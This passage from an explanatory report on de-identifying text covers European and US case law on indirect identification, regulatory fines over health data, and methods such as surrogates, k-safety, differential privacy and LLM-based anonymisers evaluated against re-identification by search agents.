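A clerk who follows only the 17 specific entries would not remove the lighthouse, the fire or the harbour master. The catch-all may not cover "keeps the lighthouse" once the town is removed, because a state may have several lighthouses. The fire shows which lighthouse it is, but the fire isn't a characteristic of hers. Only the actual-knowledge rule would require the hospital to remove the combination.

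The result then depends on who does the redacting. Staff at a clinic on the island would know that everyone remembers the fire, but staff in a records department 300 miles away might never have heard of it and could lawfully release the same words.

Under the GDPR, the letter is still personal data even if the clerk has never heard of the fire, because an outsider can look it up. Removing only the most striking clue isn't enough, because the clinic has to consider all the remaining details together.

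### The unnamed scientist in a press release

The EU's highest court applied this test to a description in *OC v Commission*. In 2020 the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which is part of the European Commission, published a press release about fraud involving a research grant of about €1.1 million. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 141*, OLAF stated in the release that some researchers paid from the grant knew nothing about the payments or joint accounts opened in their names.

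OLAF didn't name the scientist in charge, but readers could learn that she was a young Greek woman whose father worked at the university that received the grant. She sued for damages, arguing that these details made her easy to identify.

The EU's General Court, the lower of the two courts involved, dismissed her claim in May 2022. It found that she wasn't identifiable from the press release and that the release therefore contained no personal data about her.

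The Court of Justice of the European Union set that decision aside in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*. A text can identify someone indirectly, so readers may need information from elsewhere to work out who it describes. People who worked in her field and knew her career already had some of that information. According to eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, the Court of Justice also found that the General Court had distorted OLAF's final report when it held that the press release contained nothing inaccurate.

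The case went back to the General Court, which on 1 October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, according to *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025) from FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. The award was not only for the clues to her identity, because the case also concerned the presumption of innocence and OLAF's duty to keep its investigations confidential.

None of the details was rare. Greece has many young women scientists, and plenty of academics have a parent in the same profession. Standard name-finding software would have found little to remove except the nationality and the sum of money. The judgment matters to anyone who redacts text because it confirms that ordinary details, taken together, can be personal data.

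### Who has to be able to identify the person

In *OC v Commission*, the text was public. Organisations more often send a redacted text to one recipient, and then it matters whose ability to identify people counts. Under a relative approach, whether data are personal depends on who holds them, while under an absolute approach, they are personal for everyone as long as anybody can identify the person.

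The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of closing down Banco Popular Español in 2017. It then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced the names on the comments with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which could not trace the codes back to people. The SRB hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that this omission broke the law, but the General Court overturned the finding.

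In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), set the General Court's judgment aside. eucrim summarises three holdings:

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion is information about that person.
- Coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation can do when it collects the data, so the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

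The court also accepted that coding may, depending on the circumstances, make people no longer identifiable to a recipient of the data. In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, Chiara (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that identifiability depends on who holds the data. European Law Blog (2024) had argued that *OC v Commission* limited this relative approach without abolishing it, and the later judgment supports that view.

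Both cases arose under the data-protection law for the EU's own institutions. They matter more widely because that law's preamble calls for courts to interpret it in the same way as the GDPR wherever the two follow the same principles.

The relative approach helps much more with codes than with descriptions. If a hospital sends Deloitte a table with patient numbers and securely keeps the list linking them to names, Deloitte may have no way to identify the patients. But if the hospital sends a letter that mentions the lighthouse and the ferry fire, Deloitte could identify the patient from online news coverage, which the hospital can't restrict.

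### The motivated intruder test

The law doesn't prescribe a method for deciding what means people are reasonably likely to use, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends trying to identify someone, which is called the motivated intruder test. It described the test in a 2012 code of practice and kept it in the guidance it adopted in March 2025. The researchers who tested Textwash and German court verdicts borrowed the idea from this kind of guidance.

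The 2012 code describes an intruder who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who could know more. The code doesn't assume that the intruder can hack computers or will commit burglary.

Under *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, part of the ICO's current guidance, organisations can ignore a purely hypothetical chance of identification. They should consider what the information contains and who might want it, and take more precautions before publishing it than before giving it to a known recipient. They should also allow for hackers and rogue employees, and review their decisions regularly.

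An intruder with no prior knowledge is a poor model of Ingrid Solheim's neighbours, who don't need to search. The test partly makes up for this by allowing the intruder to ask questions. A stranger who had worked out the island from news reports could ring the shop and ask who "Lamps" is. But a stranger wouldn't know to ask about every detail an islander would recognise, so a text can pass the test and still expose someone to people who know them.

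The test also has to reflect the tools that ordinary people currently use. In 2012, a competent intruder had a search engine and perhaps a few hours to spend. By 2026, the intruder could have a language model that searches on its own and costs less than a dollar per text. It would be hard to argue that such a search is not reasonably likely, at least for a text that somebody has a reason to pursue. An organisation that ran the test before these tools existed can't rely on that result.

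### Jigsaw identification

Court reporters face the problem that readers can combine several articles, each of them harmless alone. British lawyers and journalists call this jigsaw identification.

Suppose a swimming club's coach is on trial, and the court has forbidden anyone to identify the club member who accused him. One newspaper reports that she was in the relay squad, which has eight members. Another reports that she joined the club last winter, as did nine other members. If only one member of the squad joined last winter, anyone who reads both newspapers can identify her, even though neither article identifies her on its own.

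The best-known recent case involves Craig Murray, a former British ambassador to Uzbekistan who wrote about the 2020 trial of Alex Salmond, Scotland's former first minister. A jury acquitted Salmond of sexual offences. According to Scottish Legal News' *Former UK ambassador held in contempt of court for Salmond case publications*, the judge made an order on the trial's second day to protect the identity of the women who had accused him. Prosecutors alleged that readers could identify four of them from material Murray published.

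Three judges found Craig Murray in contempt of court in *Her Majesty's Advocate against Craig Murray* (High Court of Justiciary, 2021). In May 2021 they sentenced him to eight months in prison but delayed the warrant for three weeks so that he could appeal (Judiciary of Scotland, *Craig Murray*, 2021). Five judges later refused his challenge to the finding, after he had served the sentence (Scottish Legal News, *Court of five judges refuses contempt of court appeal by former ambassador*).

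HIPAA's data-protection rules govern organisations that hold medical records, whereas the contempt order in the Salmond trial applied to anyone who published something about the case. A writer under such an order has to consider what others have already published. If other newspapers have reported that an unnamed swimmer was in a relay squad, a writer who hasn't read them could unknowingly reveal who it is by publishing the date the swimmer joined.

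British newspapers try to avoid identifying the child in abuse cases by agreeing on what to leave out. They name the accused adult and omit the relationship to the child, so that no reader can combine the name from one newspaper with the relationship from another. This works among editors who follow the same code, but it's much harder to arrange among thousands of people with blogs and social-media accounts.

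### Two fines over patient records

In 2026, regulators in Italy and France rejected claims by the health-data company IQVIA that its patient records were anonymous. Both cases involved databases, but the Italian one also shows the risk of leaving free text unchecked.

IQVIA's Italian subsidiary held records of about a million patients of 800 family doctors and used them for studies, some commissioned by drug companies. IQVIA paid for the software that the doctors used to manage their practices, and an add-on extracted the records and sent them to the company (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*).

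Italy's data-protection authority fined IQVIA €7 million in its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*. The European Data Protection Board summarises the findings in *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*. Each patient had a code that never changed, so anyone with the database could follow one person over the years. Combined with birth year, sex, location, diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations, the code made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means. Some records went back to 2001.

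A permanent patient code links every clue about one person, as PERSON_1 does in a redacted letter. A list of twenty years of prescriptions probably fits only one patient, even if every drug on it is common.

The company had used a method based on k-anonymity and judged the risk to be low. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the authority was unconvinced because the method takes only some of a record's details into account. The authority asked whether anyone could single out a person, link the person's records, or infer something new about them. European regulators had set out these three tests in a 2014 opinion.

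Doctors had also typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields. The add-on didn't remove them, and the company hadn't checked what it was extracting. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients and health information for about 3,080 of them.

The authority gave the company 120 days either to comply with the law, if it wants to continue, or to let the doctors anonymise the records themselves. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA reserved the right to appeal.

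The French regulator had fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May, mainly for breaking the conditions for keeping two large health databases. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that the company used the *EDPS v SRB* judgment to argue that its data were anonymous. The regulator replied that the company could identify people by combining its detailed records with public information. It also noted that, before that judgment, the company had never denied holding personal data.

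In Italy, IQVIA couldn't claim to be a mere recipient like Deloitte, because it had designed the system that collected the data. A company that buys redacted letters from a hospital would have a stronger claim, provided the letters contain no clues it can look up.

### A workable list or a broad test

The argument for a list is that people can follow it. A clerk or a computer program can check whether a letter still contains a phone number. HHS explains that Safe Harbor was meant to give hospitals a simple method, and it would be much less simple if they had to consider everything each recipient might know. A hospital that can't tell whether sharing is legal may refuse to share anything, leaving researchers who study burns without the letters.

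The argument against a list of identifiers is that nobody writing one can foresee clues like the ferry fire. HHS tried to solve this with the catch-all and the actual-knowledge rule, so HIPAA and the GDPR are closer than the 17 specific entries suggest. Both would protect a patient described as a former university president. They differ mainly in who bears the risk when a hospital doesn't know that a clue is identifying. A US hospital can usually release the clue, and the patient suffers if it turns out to be identifying. A European hospital has to find out first, and may break the law if it gets the answer wrong.

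The European rule is better for descriptive text because a list leaves out clues such as a fire or a nickname. But it is much harder to follow. A hospital can hardly predict what a court will consider reasonably likely, and even judges disagree, as they did in the two decisions about the Greek scientist. Stalla-Bourdillon, reviewing recent European cases and guidance, describes the problem as a balance between including too much and including too little.

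A broad test can also protect institutions from scrutiny. In one European Ombudsman case about access to documents, OLAF argued that role descriptions, gender-specific pronouns and contextual clues could make people identifiable. The requester wanted company names disclosed, alleging that the companies had been used for money laundering and invented tenders. In another case before the Ombudsman, the European Parliament refused to release documents about OLAF investigations, arguing that the description of the facts would identify the people involved even if their names were removed.

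Parliament's argument about identification is sound, and it is close to what the Greek scientist argued against OLAF. But almost any account of misconduct describes what somebody did, so an institution could use the same reasoning to withhold nearly all of them. EU law limits this by allowing disclosure of personal data when the requester shows a specific need in the public interest. In both cases, the institutions replied that the requester hadn't shown one.

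In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data to make the law more predictable. Under the proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, discussed the proposal that December, according to a list of official notices on amministrativo.it (2026).

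The new definition would mostly help companies that receive coded tables and have no access to the key. It might not have helped IQVIA, because the French regulator found that the company could re-identify people itself. It also wouldn't change much for Ingrid Solheim's letter, which would remain personal data for any recipient with a search engine.

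## Ways to remove or blur identifying descriptions

Before the clinic can share Ingrid Solheim's records freely, it has to deal with the lighthouse and the ferry fire as well as her name. Suppose it wants to give this follow-up note to researchers who study burns:

> Ingrid Solheim came back to the clinic in Skarvik on 24 March. She burned both palms in the ferry fire three weeks ago. Everyone calls her Lamps because she keeps the lighthouse, and the burns reopen whenever she climbs the tower ladder.

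The researchers need the last clause because it explains why the burns aren't healing. But it is also a clue to the patient's identity, since few patients climb a tower ladder.

### Five versions of one note

The table shows what a clerk could do with the note. The version with surrogates (realistic false values) changes only the names, the place and the date, as most software would. The other versions deal with every clue.

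| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "███ came back to the clinic in ███ on ███. She burned both palms ███ three weeks ago. The burns reopen ███." |
| Placeholders | "PERSON_1 came back to the clinic in PLACE_1 on DATE_1. She burned both palms in EVENT_1 three weeks ago. Everyone calls her NICKNAME_1 because she JOB_1, and the burns reopen whenever she ACTIVITY_1." |
| Generalisation | "A woman came back to a clinic in spring. She burned both palms in an accident three weeks ago. The burns reopen whenever she climbs a ladder at work." |
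| Surrogates | "Marit Dahl came back to the clinic in Torvik on 9 April. She burned both palms in the ferry fire three weeks ago. Everyone calls her Sparks because she keeps the lighthouse, and the burns reopen whenever she climbs the tower ladder." |
| Full rewriting | "Three weeks after an accident, a patient's hand burns were healing slowly because her job involved climbing." |

Deletion and placeholders hide Ingrid Solheim well, but the researchers can no longer tell why the burns reopen. The placeholders at least show that some activity reopens them.

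Generalisation, which replaces a specific expression with a broader one, suits this note best. "Climbs a ladder at work" is true, gives the researchers what they need and fits thousands of roofers, painters and electricians. It is hard to decide how far to generalise. "A fire on a boat" would be more useful than "an accident" to someone who studies fires at sea, but it would also let a stranger search for recent boat fires.

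Full rewriting gives the clerk the most freedom to change the text, and so the most room for error. For example, the clerk might confuse burns that heal slowly with burns that keep reopening, which a doctor might treat differently.

Of the five versions, the one with surrogates reads most naturally and keeps the most information, but it is also the only one that would identify her to everyone on the island.

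### A false name with a true story

Changing "Ingrid Solheim" to "Marit Dahl" doesn't change the fact that only one lighthouse keeper burned her hands in the ferry fire.

The false date doesn't help either. The note now puts the fire three weeks before 9 April, on 19 March, but newspapers reported it on 3 March, so a reader can work out that the clerk moved the date by 16 days. If the clerk moved every date in her record by the same amount, the reader can recover them all.

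*SHIELD* (2026) describes a collection of real clinical notes that uses this kind of date shifting. All of a patient's dates move by the same amount, between 3 and 90 days, so researchers can still see how long a treatment lasted. The names are false, but the stories are the ones the doctors wrote. Keeping the stories makes the notes realistic test material for de-identification software, but offers little protection to a patient whose story was in the news.

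News stories can identify patients even in records with very little text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital data that included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each.

To protect Ingrid Solheim with surrogates, the clerk would have to falsify the story too, perhaps by making her a crane operator who was burned in a hotel fire. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a large scale in *SynthWorlds*, though to test reasoning rather than protect anyone. They consistently renamed the people, places and institutions in 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata, so that a model could no longer answer questions by remembering facts about the real names. Geoffrey Hinton became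 Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and its university became the University of Metrovale.

Even this leaves clues, because Gu and colleagues changed proper names but not ordinary nouns such as "actor". Nobody tried to work out who Caleb Ardent was, so the experiment doesn't show how well such changes hide a person's identity. For a hospital, the bigger problem is that a story with so many false details may be useless. A researcher counting injuries by type of fire would miss this ferry fire and include a hotel fire that never happened.

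### Surrogates as cover for missed names

Surrogates can also conceal the names that software misses, an effect specialists call hiding in plain sight. Suppose software finds 980 of the 1,000 names in a collection of letters. If it replaces them with placeholders, every name still visible is real. With surrogates, the reader sees 1,000 names and can't easily tell which 20 are real.

*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* cites research suggesting that when software replaces identifiers with surrogates, people fail to spot about 70% of the real ones it misses. But the paper also points out a weakness in most tools, which replace a patient's name with the same surrogate each time so that the text makes sense. If a letter mentions Marit Dahl nine times and Ingrid Solheim once, a reader can guess that Ingrid Solheim is the patient's real name and connect the whole letter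 to her.

Surrogates also have to resemble the names they replace. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that matched false names to a patient's gender but not to their ethnicity. A real Vietnamese surname that the software missed might stand out among the false names of the patient's relatives. Stanford's staff also check the results by hand, but *TIDE 2.0* (2026) notes that a missed identifier is harder to find among plausible surrogates than among redaction marks. This affects a hospital's own reviewers as much as an intruder.

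Detection software seems to find surrogates about as often as the real identifiers they replace. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, tested a commercial tool made by their own company on 1,750 documents in seven languages. Eleven detectors found 75.9% of the identifiers that the tool later replaced, and 74.7% of the surrogates it put in their place. A hospital can therefore run a second detector after replacing names and expect it to work almost as well as it would on the original text. The result is weaker evidence that surrogates hide real names, because a close reader might learn to tell surrogates from real names even if detectors find them equally often.

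In the same test, the tool replaced only 78% of the marked identifiers in English clinical queries and 52% in Spanish case reports, and Bao and colleagues say it isn't enough on its own. The identifiers it left were also harder for other software to find, with the eleven detectors catching 59% of them in the original documents.

Careless surrogates can also damage a text. Bao and colleagues compared their commercial tool with Faker, a free program that generates false values and picked patients' ages at random. Faker changed a model's accuracy at identifying patients' age groups by 14 to 23 percentage points, while the commercial tool changed it by at most 2.4 points. All the methods had little effect on diagnoses.

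Hiding in plain sight works only when a missed detail is surrounded by false values of the same kind, so it can protect a surname among false surnames but not "keeps the lighthouse", the only job in the note. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces quasi-identifiers too. The software finds the risky expressions in a court judgment, and a small language model replaces each one with a phrase that suits the context. In one example, "23 October 1996" becomes "30 June".

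Four of the researchers checked 40 sentences and found no replacement that gave away the original expression. The test was small and doesn't show whether someone could identify the person from the rest of the judgment. The replacements can also make a judgment inaccurate. In another example, the software replaced a specific government's name with "Regional", so the judgment refers to "the Czech and Regional Governments". Such errors do no harm if the texts are used only to train software, as Madaan and colleagues intend, but a lawyer couldn't rely on them.

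### Methods that set a limit first

Someone who rewrites a text by hand has to judge when it is safe. Several methods instead set a limit on what the text may reveal, then change the text until it meets that limit.

Chakaravarthy and colleagues proposed k-safety in 2008. As Papadopoulou and colleagues explain, it adapts k-anonymity to text by requiring that the details left in the text about a protected person also fit at least $k - 1$ other people. The method needs a database of what outsiders could know about everyone it might have to protect.

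Papadopoulou and colleagues' program, which uses Wikidata, applies such a rule. When a combination of details fits too few people, one version masks the detail that the fewest people share. Suppose the nurse with twins who took part in a charity swim is in a region with 4,000 nurses, 8,000 parents of twins and 5,000 swimmers. With $k = 5$, any two of the details are safe, because they fit at least 50 people, but all three fit only one. The program would mask "nurse", the rarest detail, which would leave about 100 people. A researcher who studies nurses would much rather mask the swim, which would leave 80.

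The guarantee fails where the database has gaps, because the program lets through any combination that matches nobody in it. A related model, t-plausibility, counts texts instead of people and requires that a generalised text could have come from at least $t$ different originals. If "health worker" could stand for ten jobs and "a coastal town" for eight towns, there are 80 possible originals, but most of them may not describe a real person.

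C-sanitize, by David Sánchez and Montserrat Batet, uses the web as a stand-in for the reader's knowledge. It measures how strongly a word $t$ points to something the text must not reveal, $c$, by how often the two appear on the same web pages:

$$\text{PMI}(c; t) = \log_2 \frac{p(c, t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of pages that contain the word, and $p(c, t)$ is the share that contain both. In a hypothetical web of 10 million pages, 50 name Ingrid Solheim. A phrase about her lighthouse is on 40 pages, and 20 of those name her, so it supplies 16.6 bits. No phrase could supply more than 17.6. "Burns" is on 100,000 pages, only five of which name her, so it supplies 3.3 bits.

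The original paper, *C-sanitized* (2014), says the advantage of this method is that a publisher can set the guarantee in advance. In *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (2017), Sánchez and Batet concede that the first version was too inflexible, slow and inaccurate in practice. In their revised version, the publisher chooses a broader term that the text may reveal, such as "islander". If that term appears on 10,000 pages, the limit on what the text may reveal is about 10 bits. The software then has to mask or generalise the lighthouse but can leave "burns" alone. It checks combinations of words in the same way.

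This method covers far more people than Wikidata does, but it misses connections that don't appear online. If no web page connects "Lamps" with Ingrid Solheim, the nickname gets a score of zero and stays in the note.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what readers know. It adds controlled randomness, so that similar outputs could have come from different inputs. If a program $M$ replaces words one at a time, then for any two original words $x$ and $x'$ and any replacement $y$,

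$$P(M(x) = y) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(x') = y).$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the replacement reveals almost nothing about the original word. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of a given replacement differs by a factor of at most about 1.1 between any two original words. At $\varepsilon = 10$, that factor can be as high as about 22,000. The limit applies to each word separately, so a whole passage may reveal much more.

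Li and colleagues tested a program of this type, DP-MLM, on the 53 interviews whose speakers a search agent had already identified. At $\varepsilon = 10$, no agent could identify anyone, but the text was gibberish ("compassion anderson hz vascular extant") and none of the measured content survived. At $\varepsilon = 140$, where the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless, agents identified between 4 and 10 speakers and 59% of the measured content survived.

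Madaan and colleagues found a similar drawback in legal texts. They trained small language models on different versions of the texts and measured how poorly a model trained on the originals predicted their output. The score was 5 for the original texts, 12 when the risky expressions were masked and 7 when they were replaced using Madaan and colleagues' own method. For three differentially private methods, it ranged from 26 to 119. Papadopoulou and colleagues write that random changes make a text untrue, which rules them out for most medical and legal uses.

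### One model guesses and another edits

Language models can also check whether a text still reveals personal details as they rewrite it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab et al., 2025) introduced the best-known method. One model infers the writer's age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth from the text, and gives its reasons. Another makes the passages behind those inferences more general, without inventing anything. The two steps repeat until the first model can't infer any of the eight attributes or a set number of rounds is reached.

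The feedback helps because a small change of wording may not be enough. In an example from Loiseau and colleagues, the phrase "busy uni days" reveals the writer's university education. A model could still infer this when one anonymiser changed the phrase to "school days" and when another changed it to "academic days", but not when a third changed it to "weekdays".

In Ingrid Solheim's note, the first round would probably remove the lighthouse, and the second might remove the tower ladder. The ferry fire is less certain to be removed because it isn't one of the eight attributes, so it would be removed only if the model used it to guess where she lives. RAT-Bench found the same weakness, as this kind of cycle worked far better with a full list of what to hide.

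Li and colleagues built a method called AURA around the cycle to deal with clues that aren't on a fixed list. It works in four steps:

1. A model with web access tries to identify the speaker. Another model turns whatever gave the speaker away into extra categories for that interview, such as research area or publications, and adds them to the original eight attributes.
2. The cycle of guessing and editing runs for up to five rounds. AURA compares the result with the original and turns every changed passage into a numbered gap.
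3. A model writes four sets of replacements for the gaps. The rest of the interview stays word for word.
4. Other models score the four versions for privacy and for lost content, and AURA picks one.

The choice puts privacy first. AURA discards any version that is still too specific about more than two of five topics, which include occupation and region. It then picks the version that leaks least, and considers lost content only to break a tie. Here is how it would choose among four versions with invented scores:

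| Version | Topics too specific | Leakage | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 12 | 16 |

AURA discards A, rejects B because it leaks more than C and D, and chooses D over C because D loses less of the information the researchers wanted. This rule can waste useful information, since AURA would have chosen a version with a leakage score of 11 over D even if that version had lost nearly everything the researchers wanted.

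The methods give different results for an invented caterer who runs a small food business and teaches workshops at a neighbourhood kitchen shop. AURA rewrites her description as "I work as a caterer and teach cooking sessions". Staab and colleagues' method changes it to say that she works "in services" and teaches classes related to her field.

### Results on 53 interviews

Li and colleagues had three search agents try to identify the speakers after each treatment. To measure utility, or how well the text still served its purpose, they paired facts about each speaker's identity with things the speaker had said about using AI. A pair counted as kept only if a model could recover both halves from the treated text.

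| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed instruction to a model | 24 | 33 | 23 | 97% |
| One short instruction to a model | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes, with GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| AURA, added categories, with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72% |
| AURA, added categories, with Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76% |
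| AURA, added categories, with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76% |

With added categories, AURA reduced the number of people identified to 0 to 7, compared with 10 to 12 for the earlier method. It also kept more content. The two Qwen models are free to download, so in principle a hospital could do the rewriting on its own computers. But the web search step would still send clues from the text to a search engine.

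The extra categories account for most of the gain in privacy. With the same eight attributes and the same underlying model, AURA protected privacy about as well as Staab and colleagues' method: an average of 10.7 people were identified after AURA and 11 after the other method. Masking and refilling mainly helped preserve content, which improved by about six percentage points.

A single instruction is a poor substitute for either method. The detailed instruction, which included preserving as much as possible, left two to three times as many people identifiable as Staab and colleagues' method did. The short instruction protected privacy better, but volunteers found false information in half of a sample of 16 rewritten passages. Patsakis and Lykousas also found that most of the celebrities could still be identified from descriptions rewritten by GPT-3.5.

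Volunteers judged 87% of AURA's passages free of false information, compared with 81% of 16 passages from Staab and colleagues' method. Loiseau and colleagues' raters judged the Staab method's output free of invented details only 42% of the time, but they rated biographies and chatbot questions rather than interviews, and the method used a different underlying model. Even at the higher rates, someone should compare a rewritten interview with the original before a researcher quotes it.

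The test used only 53 interviews, so the identification rates are imprecise. When an agent identifies 7 of 53 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%, and even when it identifies none, the true rate could be nearly 7%. The advantage over the earlier method appeared with all three agents, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The results were also fairly stable when Li and colleagues repeated some of the searches weeks later.

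AURA offers no formal guarantee. Its first step can add categories only for clues that its agent detects, so a stronger agent might identify people from clues that AURA's agent missed.

### Robin Williams without his name

Loiseau and colleagues print eight anonymised versions of a short biography of Robin Williams. According to the biography, he began as a stand-up comedian in San Francisco and Los Angeles in the 1970s, led San Francisco's comedy renaissance and became famous as Mork in *Mork & Mindy*.

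Ordinary detection software removed the names, dates and cities, but the text still describes an American "stand-up comedian, actor, director, producer, writer, singer and voice artist" who led a city's comedy renaissance and was known for improvising. The placeholders also show that he became famous for playing a character in a show whose title is two people's names joined by "&", and that he went on to a film career. Anyone who knows American comedy could work out the title, and then his name.

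More fluent versions can be just as revealing. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, replaced his professions and the show with general phrases but kept that he was born in July 1951 and died in August 2014. Very few well-known performers would match those dates. GPT-5, following handwritten instructions, removed his dates but kept San Francisco, the mid-1970s and "a popular late-1970s sitcom".

At the other extreme, a differentially private program produced a paragraph about a performer who worked in clubs, became famous for a role and improvised energetically. That description could fit hundreds of people, so it is of little use to a reader who wants to learn about this particular performer.

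Loiseau and colleagues report averages, but not which of the eight versions their attacking model solved. Their own method automatically searches for the best instructions for each type of text, using 222 examples. With those instructions, Gemma hid 78% of the people in the biographies from the attacking model, the best result of the three open models they tuned. Gemma still included Williams's dates, so a publisher has to check each text as well as the method's average score.

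### When the identifying detail is the useful one

Gemma's utility score on the biographies was 100% because the test measured only whether software could still identify a person's occupation. Utility depends on what the reader wants to do with the texts, so a historian of comedy would give them a much lower score.

Readers often want the same details that identify a person. In Li and colleagues' interviews, AURA with the larger Qwen model kept 97.5% of what people said about AI but only 75% of the facts about who they were. Details of people's occupations were among the most likely to disappear. The resulting text works well for studying attitudes to AI in general, but poorly for testing whether physicists trust AI less than caterers do.

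The clinic could prepare different versions of Ingrid Solheim's note for different readers. Burns researchers could get a version that mentions the ladder but not the fire, and maritime investigators could get the reverse. But if the clinic published both, a reader could use the burned palms and the three weeks to match the versions and combine them. Separate versions work only if the clinic controls who sees each one, or also changes the details that appear in both.

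Sometimes no rewording can hide who a person is without removing the subject of the text. A report on the management of one particular lighthouse, for example, can't hide who its keeper is. In such cases the clinic, court or researcher has to ask for consent, restrict access or leave the material out.

### Checking by people

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* explains that developers usually test medical de-identification software against text that people have marked up. This treats human judgment as the standard, but people also miss identifying details.

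Palacios and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Language models then flagged 414 expressions that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers, including local terms such as abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. The 49 came from the ten notes where the models' and annotators' markings differed most, so some of the other flags may well have been false alarms. Marking the confirmed terms wherever they occurred in those ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531.

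The models missed things too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first missed 61 local identifiers, but it found 48 of them when Palacios and colleagues told it which kinds to look for. A clinic on the island could likewise give its software a list that included the lighthouse, the harbour office and any accident that had been in the news.

Human review is slow. The law students who marked court judgments took 22 minutes per judgment, and at that rate a million hospital letters would take about 370,000 hours. Li and colleagues suggest that AURA only mark the risky passages and a person decide how to rewrite them. This saves reviewers time, but a reviewer who looks only at marked passages won't find what the software missed.

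### Sharing without publishing

An organisation that can't make a text safe to publish can let approved researchers read it under supervision. Scotland does this for health data in secure facilities called Safe Havens. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, studied surrogates (realistic replacements for identifying details) inside one of them. Combining the two makes sense because surrogates reduce the harm if a researcher glimpses a record they shouldn't, and the facility limits who can try to identify people from the descriptions that remain.

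Controlled access lets researchers see more of the original text than a public release would, but it has drawbacks. Madaan and colleagues point out that data use agreements help only a small group of people and still carry a risk of misuse or accidental leaks. A researcher who grew up on the island might recognise Ingrid Solheim without trying to. Outsiders also find it harder to check a study if they can't see the texts behind it.

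The main advantage of controlled access is that the organisation can end it. A hospital that learns of a new way to identify patients can close a researcher's account or replace the files. Once a text is public, other people have copies that remain after the original is deleted. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing a text against several different models before release and telling participants about the remaining risk.

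How long a published text stays safe depends on what made it safe. If 1,000 people fit the description of a woman who burned her palms and climbs ladders at work, a better search engine won't help anyone identify her unless someone publishes more about her. But if the note mentions the lighthouse and is safe only because the coastguard has never put its list of keepers online, it stops being safe when the list is published.
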